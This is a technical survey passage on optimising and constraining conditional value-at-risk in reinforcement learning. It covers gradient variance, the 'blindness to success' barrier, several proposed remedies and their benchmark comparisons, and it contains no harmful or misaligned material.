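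Discarding most episodes makes the gradient estimate noisier. In the normal example, the true gradient is 1 at every α, so the variances are directly comparable. The variance of a single episode's contribution is 2 when the agent maximises the mean (with the mean as baseline) and 45 when it maximises CVaR at α = 0.05, even if the quantile is known. The CVaR agent therefore needs about 23 times as many episodes to estimate the gradient equally precisely, close to the factor of 1/α = 20 that Greenberg and colleagues give in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*.

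The factor arises because an episode contributes with probability α, and those that contribute have weights proportional to 1/α. These cancel in the mean, but the variance depends on the squared weight, so a factor of 1/α remains. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same scaling for a CVaR limit on cost. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling episodes directly from the tail and reweighting them correctly would reduce the variance to at most α times its original value.

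For very small α, the gradient estimate from a batch can depend on a single episode. Tamar and colleagues trained an agent to play Tetris with α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, so only two games were in the tail, and one of them had zero weight because it set the quantile. Sampling bad games more often, with a correction for the altered probabilities, made learning more than twice as fast.

The basic update also gives every action in an episode the same weight. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary methods usually weight an action only by the rewards that follow it, which makes it easier to tell which actions mattered. If a robot drives well for 90 steps and then crashes, the CVaR update discourages those 90 steps as much as the last few.

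### Updating the threshold and the policy at different speeds

Instead of estimating a new quantile from each batch, the agent can keep y as a number that it adjusts gradually. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, use this approach to minimise the expected cost E[C] while keeping CVaR_α(C) below a limit d. They add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

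E[C] + λ( y + E[(C − y)⁺]/α − d )

After each batch, the agent makes three updates, each with its own learning rate:

- **Threshold y (fastest).** It rises if more than a share α of episodes cost at least y, and falls if fewer do.
- **Policy θ (intermediate).** It follows an ordinary policy gradient in which each episode has the cost C + (λ/α)(C − y)⁺.
- **Multiplier λ (slowest).** It rises if the estimated CVaR exceeds d and falls if the estimate is below d, but never below zero.

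The proof requires the ratio of each slower learning rate to the next faster one to shrink to zero. The policy then learns as if y had already settled at the current VaR, and λ changes as if y and the policy had both settled. Learning rates of i^(−0.6) for y, i^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/i for λ meet the conditions. After 10,000 updates, they are about 0.004, 0.0006 and 0.0001. If CVaR is the objective, there is no multiplier λ and two rates are enough.

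Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove convergence to a local saddle point, where no small change to y or θ lowers the expression and no change to λ raises it. Their analysis allows discrete costs, unlike the theorem of Tamar and colleagues. However, they give no rate of convergence, and Tamar and colleagues argue that the slowest learning rate makes such methods slow overall.

In practice, y can lag behind a policy that changes quickly. A wrong y can only raise the estimated CVaR on average, so the error makes the constraint more conservative. But the policy update then penalises the wrong set of episodes. It misses some of the worst α fraction when y is too high and includes episodes outside that fraction when y is too low.

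Chow and Ghavamzadeh compared this method with an ordinary policy gradient in a test where a buyer decides when to accept a fluctuating price. The method reduced the CVaR of the cost from 2.09 to 1.76 and the share of episodes that cost more than the limit from 5.8% to 1.2%, but it raised the mean cost from 0.88 to 1.11.

### Blindness to success

Suppose a robot has to reach a target before time runs out. It fails in 25% of episodes, always with a return of −32, and gets a higher return in the rest. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes are all failures, so q̂ is −32 and every weight is −32 − (−32) = 0. The update is therefore zero, even though the robot succeeds in 75% of episodes.

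Greenberg and colleagues call this failure blindness to success. They say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst β of its returns are identical. If β exceeds α, the agent can learn only from a batch in which fewer than αN episodes are at the barrier, because only then does a better return enter the tail. They prove that

P(any such batch in n steps) ≤ n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

The bound for a single batch is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to fall from its true value. If the batch contains at least αN failures, the update is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the next batch has the same chance of escape. Adding these chances over n steps gives the factor of n.

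In their worked case, N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25. A batch contains 100 failures on average, and escape requires fewer than 20. The probability of escape is at most exp(−32), or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, for one batch and about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ over a million steps.

The bound is weak when the barrier is only slightly wider than the tail. At β = 0.06, a batch of 400 episodes contains 24 failures on average, and about 17% of batches have fewer than 20, so the agent would soon escape. Larger batches make escape from a wide barrier less likely because the share of failures varies less. Even with 40 episodes per batch, only about one batch in 7,000 would allow an update at β = 0.25.

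The gradient vanishes because CVaR itself is flat. If the robot's failure rate falls from 25% to 10%, its CVaR at α = 0.05 remains at −32, and it starts to rise only when failures drop below 5%. A more accurate gradient estimate would therefore not help. Neither would subtracting a baseline from all N episodes, because all the weights are zero and so is their average. The remedies tested on small tasks change the objective during training, the episodes used, or the form of the policy.

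Momentum carries part of earlier updates into the next one, so the policy keeps moving for a while after the gradient vanishes. Greenberg and colleagues found that this did not get their agent past the barrier in a maze task. They explain that the earlier updates had led the policy to the barrier.

Mead and colleagues note that barriers are most likely early in training. An untrained agent often achieves nothing before time runs out and gets the same low return each time. Luo, Pan and colleagues observed such a flat tail with a random policy in a maze (*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, 2024). Tamar and colleagues saw no problem with discrete scores in their Tetris experiments, but they started from a policy already partly trained with an ordinary policy gradient.

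A CVaR constraint can have the same problem. Suppose a car crashes in 20% of episodes, each crash costs 50, and the limit on the cost CVaR at α = 0.05 is 10. The CVaR is 50, and it stays at 50 if the crash rate falls to 15%. With y at the VaR, the constraint term's policy gradient is zero, however large λ is. The mean-return term still has a gradient, but it may push the policy toward faster driving and more crashes.

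Convergence theorems do not rule out this failure. In *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) compute the CVaR gradient from a learned cost distribution instead of the worst sampled episodes. They prove that their algorithm takes a finite number of steps to reach an approximately stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, but a policy at a barrier is already at such a point.

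### Continuous returns and slow learning

An exact barrier requires more than a fraction α of episodes to have identical returns. This cannot happen if returns vary continuously, so the gradient is then generally nonzero. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a very small amount of smooth noise to discrete returns so that their theorem applies, but the gradient this noise creates is correspondingly small.

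Suppose the robot's failures return −32 plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. At α = 0.05, the tail consists of the failures with the most negative noise. If the failure rate falls from 25% to 20%, CVaR rises from −32 − 1.40σ to −32 − 1.27σ, a gain of 0.0013 when σ = 0.01. An optimiser that rescales small gradients can enlarge the step, but it enlarges the sampling error by the same factor.

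If the agent can influence how returns vary among failed episodes, the CVaR policy gradient may improve those returns without teaching the agent to succeed. Suppose failed episodes return between −33 and −31 depending on how much energy the robot uses. The gradient then mainly teaches the robot to save energy while failing, which raises CVaR but may bring the robot no closer to the target.

Failures also carry little information about how to succeed when they are common. Scores average to zero over all episodes, so if a share β of episodes fail,

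E[S | failure] = −((1 − β)/β) · E[S | success]

At β = 0.9, the average score of the failures is a ninth as large as that of the successes. If individual scores are equally noisy in both groups, an agent learning only from failures needs 81 times as many samples as one learning only from successes to estimate the direction equally precisely. The CVaR policy gradient discards all the successes, and at α = 0.05 it also discards most of the failures.

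Greenberg and colleagues note that an agent can still learn without the successes if some episodes in the tail are worse than others, because it can learn to avoid the worst ones. For example, if some failures are collisions that return −100 and others are timeouts that return −32, the update discourages collisions. Once collisions are rare enough for timeouts to fill most of the tail, only the remaining collisions have nonzero weight. When no collisions are left, the worst returns are all −32 and the policy has reached a barrier, provided that timeouts still make up more than α of all episodes.

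## Experiments on small tasks with a known safe answer

Researchers can tell whether a risk-averse agent has failed by testing it on a small task whose CVaR-optimal behaviour is obvious, such as a maze with a detour around a hazard. An agent that walks through the hazard or never reaches the goal has clearly failed. On an ordinary benchmark, a poor CVaR might mean that the agent learned badly or that the task is hard.

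### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues designed the Guarded Maze, in which an agent starts at a random point in the lower half and moves in four directions, with some noise. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32 in total, and earns 16 for reaching the goal. The shortest route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. If the guard is there, the agent receives a random penalty, exponentially distributed with mean 32. A longer route avoids the zone. The agent does not know in advance whether the guard is there.

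The toll averages only 6.4 per crossing, so the short route has the best mean return. At α = 0.05, however, the worst 5% of episodes on that route are the quarter of guarded episodes with the highest tolls, which average 76.

| Behaviour | CVaR of the return at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Always reach the goal by the long route | −16 or better |
| Never reach the goal or the guard | −32 |
| Always take the short route | Below −60 |

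The long route is best, but avoiding both the guard and the goal is better than taking the short route. An agent that learns to avoid the guard before it masters the long route can therefore get stuck at −32, where the CVaR policy gradient vanishes.

Greenberg and colleagues trained an agent with the method of Tamar and colleagues for 250 updates, each using the 20 worst of 400 episodes. In some batches, up to half of the episodes took the long route, but none of these was ever among the 20 worst. In most updates, none of the 20 reached the guard or the goal, so they all returned −32 and the gradient was zero.

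Larger batches do not help, and neither does starting from a policy already trained to maximise the mean, because it favours the short route.

### Lowering α gradually and sampling harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimisation), has two parts. The first is a schedule for the tail fraction, which starts at 1, where every episode counts, and falls linearly to α over the first 80% of training. Successful episodes can therefore influence the policy early on. In the maze, the fraction is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200.

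The second part makes the simulator produce more episodes with difficult conditions:

1. Run 80 episodes with the original guard settings and 320 with altered settings.
2. Select the worst episodes, which make up at least a fifth of those with altered settings. Set the new guard probability and mean toll to the weighted averages among them.
3. In the policy update, weight each episode from the altered settings by its probability under the original settings divided by its probability under the altered ones.

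If the altered settings raise the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and leave the toll unchanged, an episode with a guard has a weight of 0.25 and one without has a weight of 4.

CeSoR learned the long route, but neither of its two parts did so alone. With only the altered sampling, the updates still left out successful episodes. With only the schedule, the updates included successful long-route episodes, but the agent learned the short route because the early updates were close to risk-neutral.

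Greenberg and colleagues explain that the schedule exposes the agent to good strategies while the sampler tests them under bad conditions. This explanation is incomplete, because exact weights cancel the oversampling on average, so the expected update would still favour the short route while the tail fraction is near 1. The sampler does reduce noise in the tail, and the researchers also clip the weights to between 0.2 and 5, which may add caution. For example, if the guard's probability rises to 0.9, an episode without a guard should have a weight of 8 but gets 5, so guarded episodes make up 29% of the total weight instead of 20%.

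Another test of CeSoR is a driving task in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds and must stay close without colliding. The leader chooses an action every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002, so about 4% of episodes include an emergency stop. With α = 0.01 and 400 episodes per update, only four episodes are in the tail. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its car kept a greater distance, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR agent had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral one.

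The safe answer is less definite here than in the maze, because nobody knows the optimal following distance. It is also less definite in a third task, in which agents allocated servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more during peaks. CeSoR achieved a better CVaR and lowered the mean less.

CeSoR requires control over the conditions that make an episode dangerous. Controlling them is easy in a simulator with a setting for the guard, but harder on a real road, where a designer might choose the time of day but can't control when another driver brakes.

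### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues avoid altering the simulator by changing the form of the policy:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s)

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each state. The CVaR policy gradient trains π′ and w. The risk-neutral part helps the agent reach the goal from the start, so identical failures no longer fill the worst α fraction of returns.

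They tested this on a simpler maze, a 6 × 6 grid with a fixed starting point. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 10, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Instead of a guard, the maze has one cell that adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 30 to the reward. The short route takes 9 steps and the safe route takes 11, so the safe route's mean return is only 2 points lower. At α = 0.1, the safe route's CVaR is about −1, compared with −52 for the short route.

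In 10 training runs with different random seeds and 50 episodes per update, the ordinary CVaR policy gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the mixture learned to favor the safe route. The researchers supplied the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance, which made the task much easier. The learned w(s) was high only near the start, which is the only place where the two routes require different actions.

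For harder tasks, the agent learns πⁿ from all its stored episodes. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land without crashing, and the reward for landing on the right has added noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. With α = 0.1 and 30 episodes per update, the mixture landed on the left more often than a risk-neutral agent and earned a similar return. Two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, used α = 0.2 and 15 episodes per update, which leaves only three episodes in the tail. In both, the ordinary CVaR agent stayed near its starting point, while the mixture moved away from a noisy region.

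Mixtures suit problems where the safe and risk-neutral actions agree in most states. Luo and colleagues give the example of a driver on an empty highway, who has no reason to drive differently to avoid risk. If the two policies choose different actions throughout an episode, the risk-neutral part of the mixture can lead the agent towards the hazard.

### Weighting costs by the predicted chance of a bad episode

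The ordinary update uses an episode fully if it ends in the tail and ignores it otherwise. *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) instead weights each cost by the probability, given what has happened so far, that the episode will end in the tail. Kim and Min later developed a Q-learning version.

If a robot incurs a cost of 3 and then has a 20% chance of ending in the tail, the ordinary method counts that cost as 3 in 20% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The predictive method counts it as 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but the variance from this source falls from 1.44 to 0. Kim and Min prove that the weighting never increases the variance of an individual cost term, but they do not prove this for the whole gradient, because its terms depend on one another.

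The method trains a predictor alongside the policy and the VaR threshold. If the policy depends only on the current state, the predictor needs just the next state and the difference between the accumulated cost and the threshold. The method's central equality assumes there are no ties at the threshold, so it does not cover a barrier where all failures are identical. The theory of the Q-learning version also excludes ties.

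Kim and Min tested the method on a continuous version of blackjack. A player repeatedly draws a number between 0 and 4, adds it to a total, and receives a penalty of about 30 if the total passes 21. The policy has one parameter, a soft threshold for stopping. The best threshold is about 16.4 for the mean and 14.2 for CVaR at α = 0.1. Each update used 16 episodes, so the tail contained only one or two.

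| Where they measured the gradient | Variance, predictive method | Variance, ordinary CVaR gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for the mean | 33.66 | 96.92 |
| Best threshold for CVaR | 6.71 | 24.67 |

The ordinary method would need about three to four times as many episodes to match this precision. The predictive method also reached the correct threshold sooner with the same learning rate. But its predictor had only 12 parameters and started from values already fitted to the initial policy. The player also began with a reasonable strategy, so the experiment did not test whether the method can escape blindness to success.

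In a second test, agents traded a pair of stocks using historical prices. The predictive method earned the highest cumulative return, but cumulative return doesn't measure tail risk, and the correct cautious policy for this task is unknown.

### Capping good returns

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but replace any return above a cap with the cap, and train the agent to maximise the mean capped return. They prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, every policy that maximises the mean capped return also maximises CVaR.

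The proof divides the capped returns into the worst α fraction and the rest. The worst α fraction contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR to the capped mean, and the rest contributes at most 1 − α times the cap. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, so any policy that matches its capped mean must reach both too.

The cap can be applied step by step. After each reward, the agent receives the change in its capped running total. For rewards of 3, 4 and −6 with a cap of 5:

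| Step | Reward | Running total | Capped total | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | −6 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

The new rewards add up to 1, the original return. The agent gets no reward for the 2 points above the cap and no penalty for losing them later. Without discounting, the method of Muni and colleagues gives the same rewards.

The cap can also remove blindness to success. If failures return −32 and successes return −4, a cap of −4 leaves both values unchanged, so the agent gains by succeeding more often, even when every return in the tail is a failure.

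The designer usually does not know the correct cap, so Mead and colleagues move it gradually towards the current policy's VaR. This could lower the cap to −32 and bring the problem back, so they also set a minimum. The CVaR of any policy is a valid minimum, because it cannot exceed the best policy's VaR. In practice, they often start slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

They made the Guarded Maze harder by removing the 32-point limit on step costs and allowing up to 161 steps. Taking the short route now has a better CVaR than never arriving, so an agent is more likely to settle for it. At α = 0.05, with six seeds per method, the results were:

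| Method | Safe route | Short route | Did not reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

CVaR-PPO applies proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each policy change, to the worst fraction α of episodes. If CVaR-PPO were as reliable as return capping, a gap this large in favour of return capping would occur about 3% of the time. In a grid version of the maze at α = 0.2, both methods consistently learned the safe route, but return capping needed about half as many steps.

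Excessive caution also appears outside mazes, in a betting game. The player starts with 16 tokens, makes six bets and wins each with probability 0.8. Betting everything every time gives the highest mean, but it loses all the tokens in 74% of games. At α = 0.2, the ordinary CVaR agent learned to bet nothing, while return capping achieved a higher CVaR.

Results in the mazes depended heavily on the minimum cap. When Mead and colleagues set it to the best policy's VaR, which is correct in theory, agents tended to learn the short route. Lower minimums worked better. The researchers suggest that with a low cap, the extra length of the safe route makes no difference to the agent at first, so the agent explores more. The theorem identifies the best policy for a given cap but does not guarantee that training will find it.

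In Lunar Lander, basing the minimum on a very conservative policy did not work consistently. The researchers instead based it on the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 environment steps to train.

### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage start from the definition of CVaR as the average of the quantiles in the worst α. They combine the ordinary CVaR gradient with a second update that tries to raise those quantiles. The second update uses a quantile critic and works as follows:

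1. At the start of each episode, draw a quantile level between 0 and α, and look up the critic's predicted return at that level.
2. After each reward, subtract it from this target and adjust for discounting. Find the lowest level at which the critic's prediction for the new state is at least the new target.
3. Make an action more likely if the outcomes that follow it tend to exceed the predicted quantile, and less likely if they tend to fall below it.

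Good outcomes contribute to learning because, at level 0.05, an outcome above the prediction has a weight of 0.05, while one below it has a weight of −0.95. The average weight is 0.04 for an action whose outcome has a 1% chance of falling below the prediction, and −0.15 when that chance is 20%.

It is less clear why this helps at a barrier. The average of the tail quantiles is CVaR itself, so its exact gradient would also be zero there. In practice, the update compares outcomes with the critic's predictions at each state rather than following the exact gradient, and these comparisons can favour some actions even when whole episodes tie. Luo and Delage say it is unknown whether these updates converge to the best policy from any starting point. In two of their three tasks, but not in the maze, they reduced the weight of the quantile term to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR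 gradient with its usual convergence properties.

### Comparing the remedies

Luo and Delage compared several methods on the same tasks, with 20 episodes per update and 10 seeds. The maze was based on the grid version with a noisy cell. In Inverted Pendulum, an agent balances a pole on a cart and receives noisy rewards on one side of the track.

| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Lunar Lander, α = 0.2 | Inverted Pendulum, α = 0.2 |
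|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CVaR gradient | Failed | Learned slowly | Learned slowly but was cautious |
| Mixture policy | Not included | Slightly better than the ordinary gradient | Faster than the ordinary gradient but slower than the others |
| Predictive CVaR gradient | Improved, then failed | Failed | High return, but not consistently cautious |
| Return capping | High return, but not always the safe route | High return, but landed on the left less reliably | High return, but not consistently cautious |
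| Quantile gradients | Learned the safe route quickly | High return, almost always landed on the left | High return and cautious |

Quantile gradients did best overall, but the settings may have put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. In the maze, return capping used a cap of 0, close to the best policy's VaR. Mead and colleagues had found that a cap near this VaR tended to produce the short route in their own mazes, so a lower cap might have done better. The predictive method needed a neural network to predict tail probabilities from accumulated rewards, while Kim and Min's blackjack predictor was much simpler. Luo and Delage consider the need for this network a likely reason the method failed in the maze.

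The results for mixture policies also depend on the version of Lunar Lander. Mead and colleagues pointed out that zero-mean noise does not create a conflict between risk and return, because landing on the left can maximise both the mean and CVaR. They added 70 points to the average reward for landing on the right, and the mixture then converged to the risk-neutral policy. But they had trained the mixture's risk-neutral part in advance, which Luo and colleagues had found often leads to a poor cautious policy.

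The comparison excluded CeSoR because it requires control over the environment's randomness. The remedies' other requirements, and the settings in their original tests, also differ:

| Method | Main requirement | α | Data per update | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeSoR | Control over dangerous conditions | 0.05 in the maze, 0.01 in driving | 400 episodes | Not given in the main text |
| Mixture policy | Safe and risk-neutral actions agree in most states | 0.1 or 0.2 | 15 to 50 episodes | 10 |
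| Predictive CVaR gradient | Accurate predictor of tail probability | 0.1 in blackjack | 16 episodes | Not stated |
| Return capping | Good estimate of the best policy's VaR | 0.05 or 0.2 in the mazes | 10,000 or 1,000 steps | 6 in the harder maze |
| Quantile gradients | Accurate quantile critic | 0.1 or 0.2 | 20 episodes | 10 |

These differences make rankings of methods across papers unreliable. CeSoR's 400 episodes leave 20 in the tail at α = 0.05, while Luo and Delage's 20 episodes leave two at α = 0.1. In each paper, the researchers' own method performed best, so an independent comparison with equal tuning effort would be valuable.

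### What small tasks cannot show

A method that succeeds in every run may still be unreliable if there are few runs. At 95% confidence, six successes in six runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%, and ten in ten with a rate as high as 26%. These limits account only for the randomness of training on one task, not for differences between tasks.

The hazards are also much more common than many real catastrophes. An agent that always takes the short route in the Guarded Maze meets the guard in about 80 of every 400 episodes, so it has plenty of evidence that the route is dangerous. The maze tests whether the agent can learn from that evidence, but not whether it can detect a catastrophe that occurs once in 100,000 episodes.

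Under static CVaR, the best action can depend on the rewards already collected. A fixed safe route also avoids this difficulty, so a policy based only on the current position can solve these mazes. Past results do matter in the betting game, but its state includes the number of tokens, so the agent does not need memory.

The safe answer can be ambiguous even when it seems obvious. Luo and Delage left out HalfCheetah and Ant, two of the tasks on which the mixture policy had succeeded, because agents could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, so moving away from the noisy region was not a clear sign of caution. They describe designing tasks with meaningful risk-averse goals as a separate research problem.

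## Benchmark comparisons: CVaR in actor-critic agents and as a cost constraint

Most of the maze experiments updated a policy from whole episodes. Experiments on larger benchmarks, with simulated robots and vehicles, mostly use actor-critic agents, in which a policy network (the actor) learns from a critic's predictions. Nobody knows the best possible policy on these benchmarks, so papers compare agents by their reward and safety cost. How much these comparisons reveal about CVaR depends on how each agent estimated the tail and which costs the paper reports.

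### Differentiating CVaR through a critic

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an agent called O-RAAC that maximises CVaR in this way. Its critic is an implicit quantile network that also takes the action as an input, so automatic differentiation can calculate how each predicted quantile would change if the action changed slightly. One actor update has four steps:

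1. Take a batch of states from the stored data, and let the actor choose an action a = π(s) in each.
2. Draw several levels τ between 0 and α, and average the critic's predictions Z(s, a; τ) to estimate CVaR.
3. Differentiate this average with respect to the action, and then differentiate the action with respect to the actor's weights.
4. Average over the batch and move the weights in the direction that raises CVaR.

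Suppose that in some state the critic predicts a return of 20v − 15v² at the lowest 10% of quantile levels and 20v at the rest, where v is the driving speed. At v = 1, the mean return rises by 17 per unit of speed, so a risk-neutral actor accelerates. The CVaR at α = 0.1 falls by 10 per unit of speed, so a risk-averse actor slows down.

Every stored state contributes a slope to this update, whereas the CVaR policy gradient discards 1 − α of the episodes. The update can also help with blindness to success. At the start of an episode, the worst α of predicted returns may all be failures whatever the actor does, but near the goal the actor's choice may still change the predicted tail. However, the actor depends on the critic's slopes, which can be wrong even when the critic's values are accurate. The bounds on CVaR error from the analysis of quantile critics limit only errors in predicted values.

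Because O-RAAC learns from a fixed dataset, the actor's next action may be unlike any in the data, yet bootstrapping requires the critic to evaluate it. Armengol Urpí and colleagues therefore train a generative model to imitate the actions in the data, and the actor only makes a small adjustment to an imitated action.

They first tested a version without the imitation component, called RAAC, on a car that risks large penalties in part of its route to a goal:

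| Agent | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Mean return | Risky steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC, quantile critic | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| WCPG, normal-distribution critic | 15.8 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG, risk-neutral | 15.6 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |

WCPG also optimises CVaR, but it models returns as normally distributed, and it drove like the risk-neutral agent. Only RAAC stopped accelerating before the risky region.

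The actor's objective is the CVaR of the return from each state, averaged over stored states. This is greedy selection for continuous actions, so it has the same problem of applying the same α at every state. Armengol Urpí and colleagues cite a 2010 theorem of Ruszczyński's to justify using a memoryless policy, but that theorem concerns nested risk measures, whereas the best policy for static CVaR can depend on past rewards.

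### Turning a limit into a penalty

A cost limit needs a second critic, for the cost return, and some way of trading reward against cost. The usual way is the Lagrangian from Chow and Ghavamzadeh's three-speed algorithm, with reward as the objective:

E[G] − λ(CVaR_α(C) − d)

The actor maximises this expression, while the multiplier λ follows

λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated CVaR − d))

where η is a learning rate. With Janson and Pavone, Chow and Ghavamzadeh later extended the approach to limits on the probability of a high cost, in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2017).

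Suppose the limit is 25, and nine of the last ten episodes cost 10 while one cost 100. The mean is 19, so a multiplier based on the mean falls by 6η. The CVaR is 28 at α = 0.5 and 100 at α = 0.1, so a multiplier based on CVaR rises by 3η or 75η, respectively. Keswani and colleagues prove that the CVaR signal is never weaker than the mean signal, because CVaR is at least as large as the mean.

Agents get their CVaR estimates from different sources. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), by Yang, Simão and colleagues, uses the cost critic. Keswani and colleagues object that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent exceeds the limit. Their SL-SAC agent still uses the critic to train the actor, but it updates the penalty weight λ from the observed costs of recent episodes.

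Using observed costs avoids the critic's errors but brings back the problem of small samples. In the earlier example, a catastrophe has a cost of 1,000 and a probability of 0.002. If α = 0.01, the limit is 150 and the window is 100 episodes, the true CVaR is 200, so λ should rise. But 82% of windows contain no catastrophe, and λ then falls by 150η at each update. When a catastrophe does occur, λ rises by 850η at every update until that episode leaves the window. λ therefore rises on average, as it should, but only in bursts after a catastrophe has already occurred.

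### Trust regions and barriers

A multiplier changes only after the estimated cost has changed. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017 for limits on mean cost, instead checks the limit before each update. It uses episodes from the current policy to predict a candidate policy's reward and cost, and considers only candidates within a trust region, where action probabilities stay close to those of the current policy. CVaR-CPO, by Zhang, Leng and colleagues, applies this method to a limit on CVaR, using a distributional cost critic.

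The method comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit. For mean cost, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* restates it, the overshoot is at most

√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)² · A

where δ is the size of the trust region and A is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy at any state (how much more it is predicted to cost than the old one). With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the bound is 140, so a limit of 25 guarantees only a mean cost below 165. The bound also ignores errors in estimating costs and advantages.

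Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, replace the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, adding ln(d − CVaR) divided by a constant to the objective, where d is the CVaR limit. The logarithm is 2.3 when the policy's CVaR is 10 below the limit, 0 when it is 1 below, and −2.3 when it is 0.1 below, so the penalty becomes steep only near the limit. The barrier is undefined for a policy that already exceeds the limit, and if the critic underestimates the cost, the policy can cross the true limit before the penalty becomes steep.

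### Estimating the tail from a mean and a variance

The 2021 version of WCSAC predicts only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost return, and assumes a normal distribution. CVaR is then

μ + σ φ(z)/α

where z is the standard normal quantile at level 1 − α and φ is the normal density. The factor φ(z)/α is 2.06 at α = 0.05 and 2.67 at α = 0.01.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the same two numbers but makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its agent, Canary, enforces a limit on VaR through Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a variable can exceed its mean by a given amount. The constraint amounts to

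μ + σ √((1 − α)/α) ≤ d

The left side is the largest VaR that any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ can have. It is also the largest CVaR, so the constraint limits CVaR too, provided that μ and σ are correct.

In the catastrophe example, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 44.7:

| α | True CVaR | Normal formula | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 94 | 197 |
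| 0.01 | 200 | 121 | 447 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 144 | 1,000 |

The normal formula overestimates CVaR at α = 0.05 and greatly underestimates it at the stricter levels. With the formula at α = 0.01, this policy would pass a limit of 150 even though its true CVaR is higher. With the Cantelli bound, no unsafe policy passes here, but at α = 0.01 this policy would fail a limit of 300 that it actually meets. The bound is exact at α = 0.002, because no other cost distribution with the same mean and variance has a higher CVaR at that level than this policy's, where the cost is either 0 or 1,000.

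Canary's experiments show how badly a normal distribution can underestimate the probability of high costs. At the end of training, the cost limit was a median of 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost on one task and 5.0 on another. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about one in a billion on the first task and one in ten million on the second. The observed rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher, respectively.

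SDAC, a trust-region method by Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) for several cost limits at once, also constrains the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this measure is not coherent. If one policy always has a cost of 100, and another has a cost of 100 in 98% of episodes and zero in the rest, the second is never worse. But with a multiplier of 2.67 on the standard deviation, the second scores 135 and the first scores 100, because the zero-cost episodes add variance.

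SL-SAC and the 2023 version of WCSAC use IQN critics instead, which can represent a tail of any shape but get few training samples at its far end.

Canary needs the square of the cost return, but a critic learns sums of per-step costs, and the square is not such a sum. The paper solves this by giving the agent its accumulated cost y as an extra input and replacing each step's cost c with c² + 2yc, ignoring discounting. If two steps cost 3 and 4, the new costs are 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of 7.

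### Why strict limits make the estimates noisy

The same paper analyses the relative variance of each method's estimates, meaning the variance divided by the square of the true value. An episode that does not count towards an estimate contributes zero. If a share q of episodes counts, the average over N episodes has a relative variance of

(R/q − 1)/N

where R is at least 1 and measures how much the contributions vary among the episodes that count. The methods differ mainly in q:

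- For a direct estimate of how often the cost exceeds the limit, q is that probability, so a safer policy gives a noisier estimate.
- For CVaR, q is α.
- For the Cantelli bound, q is the probability f that an episode has any cost at all.

With 400 episodes and α = 0.01, the CVaR gradient estimate has a relative variance of at least 0.25, so its typical error is at least half the gradient's length. At α = 0.001, the typical error is at least 1.6 times the gradient's length, and the agent mostly follows noise. The gradient estimate stays this noisy even when costs have a maximum, although the estimate of CVaR itself can then be accurate, because at small α all tail costs are close to that maximum.

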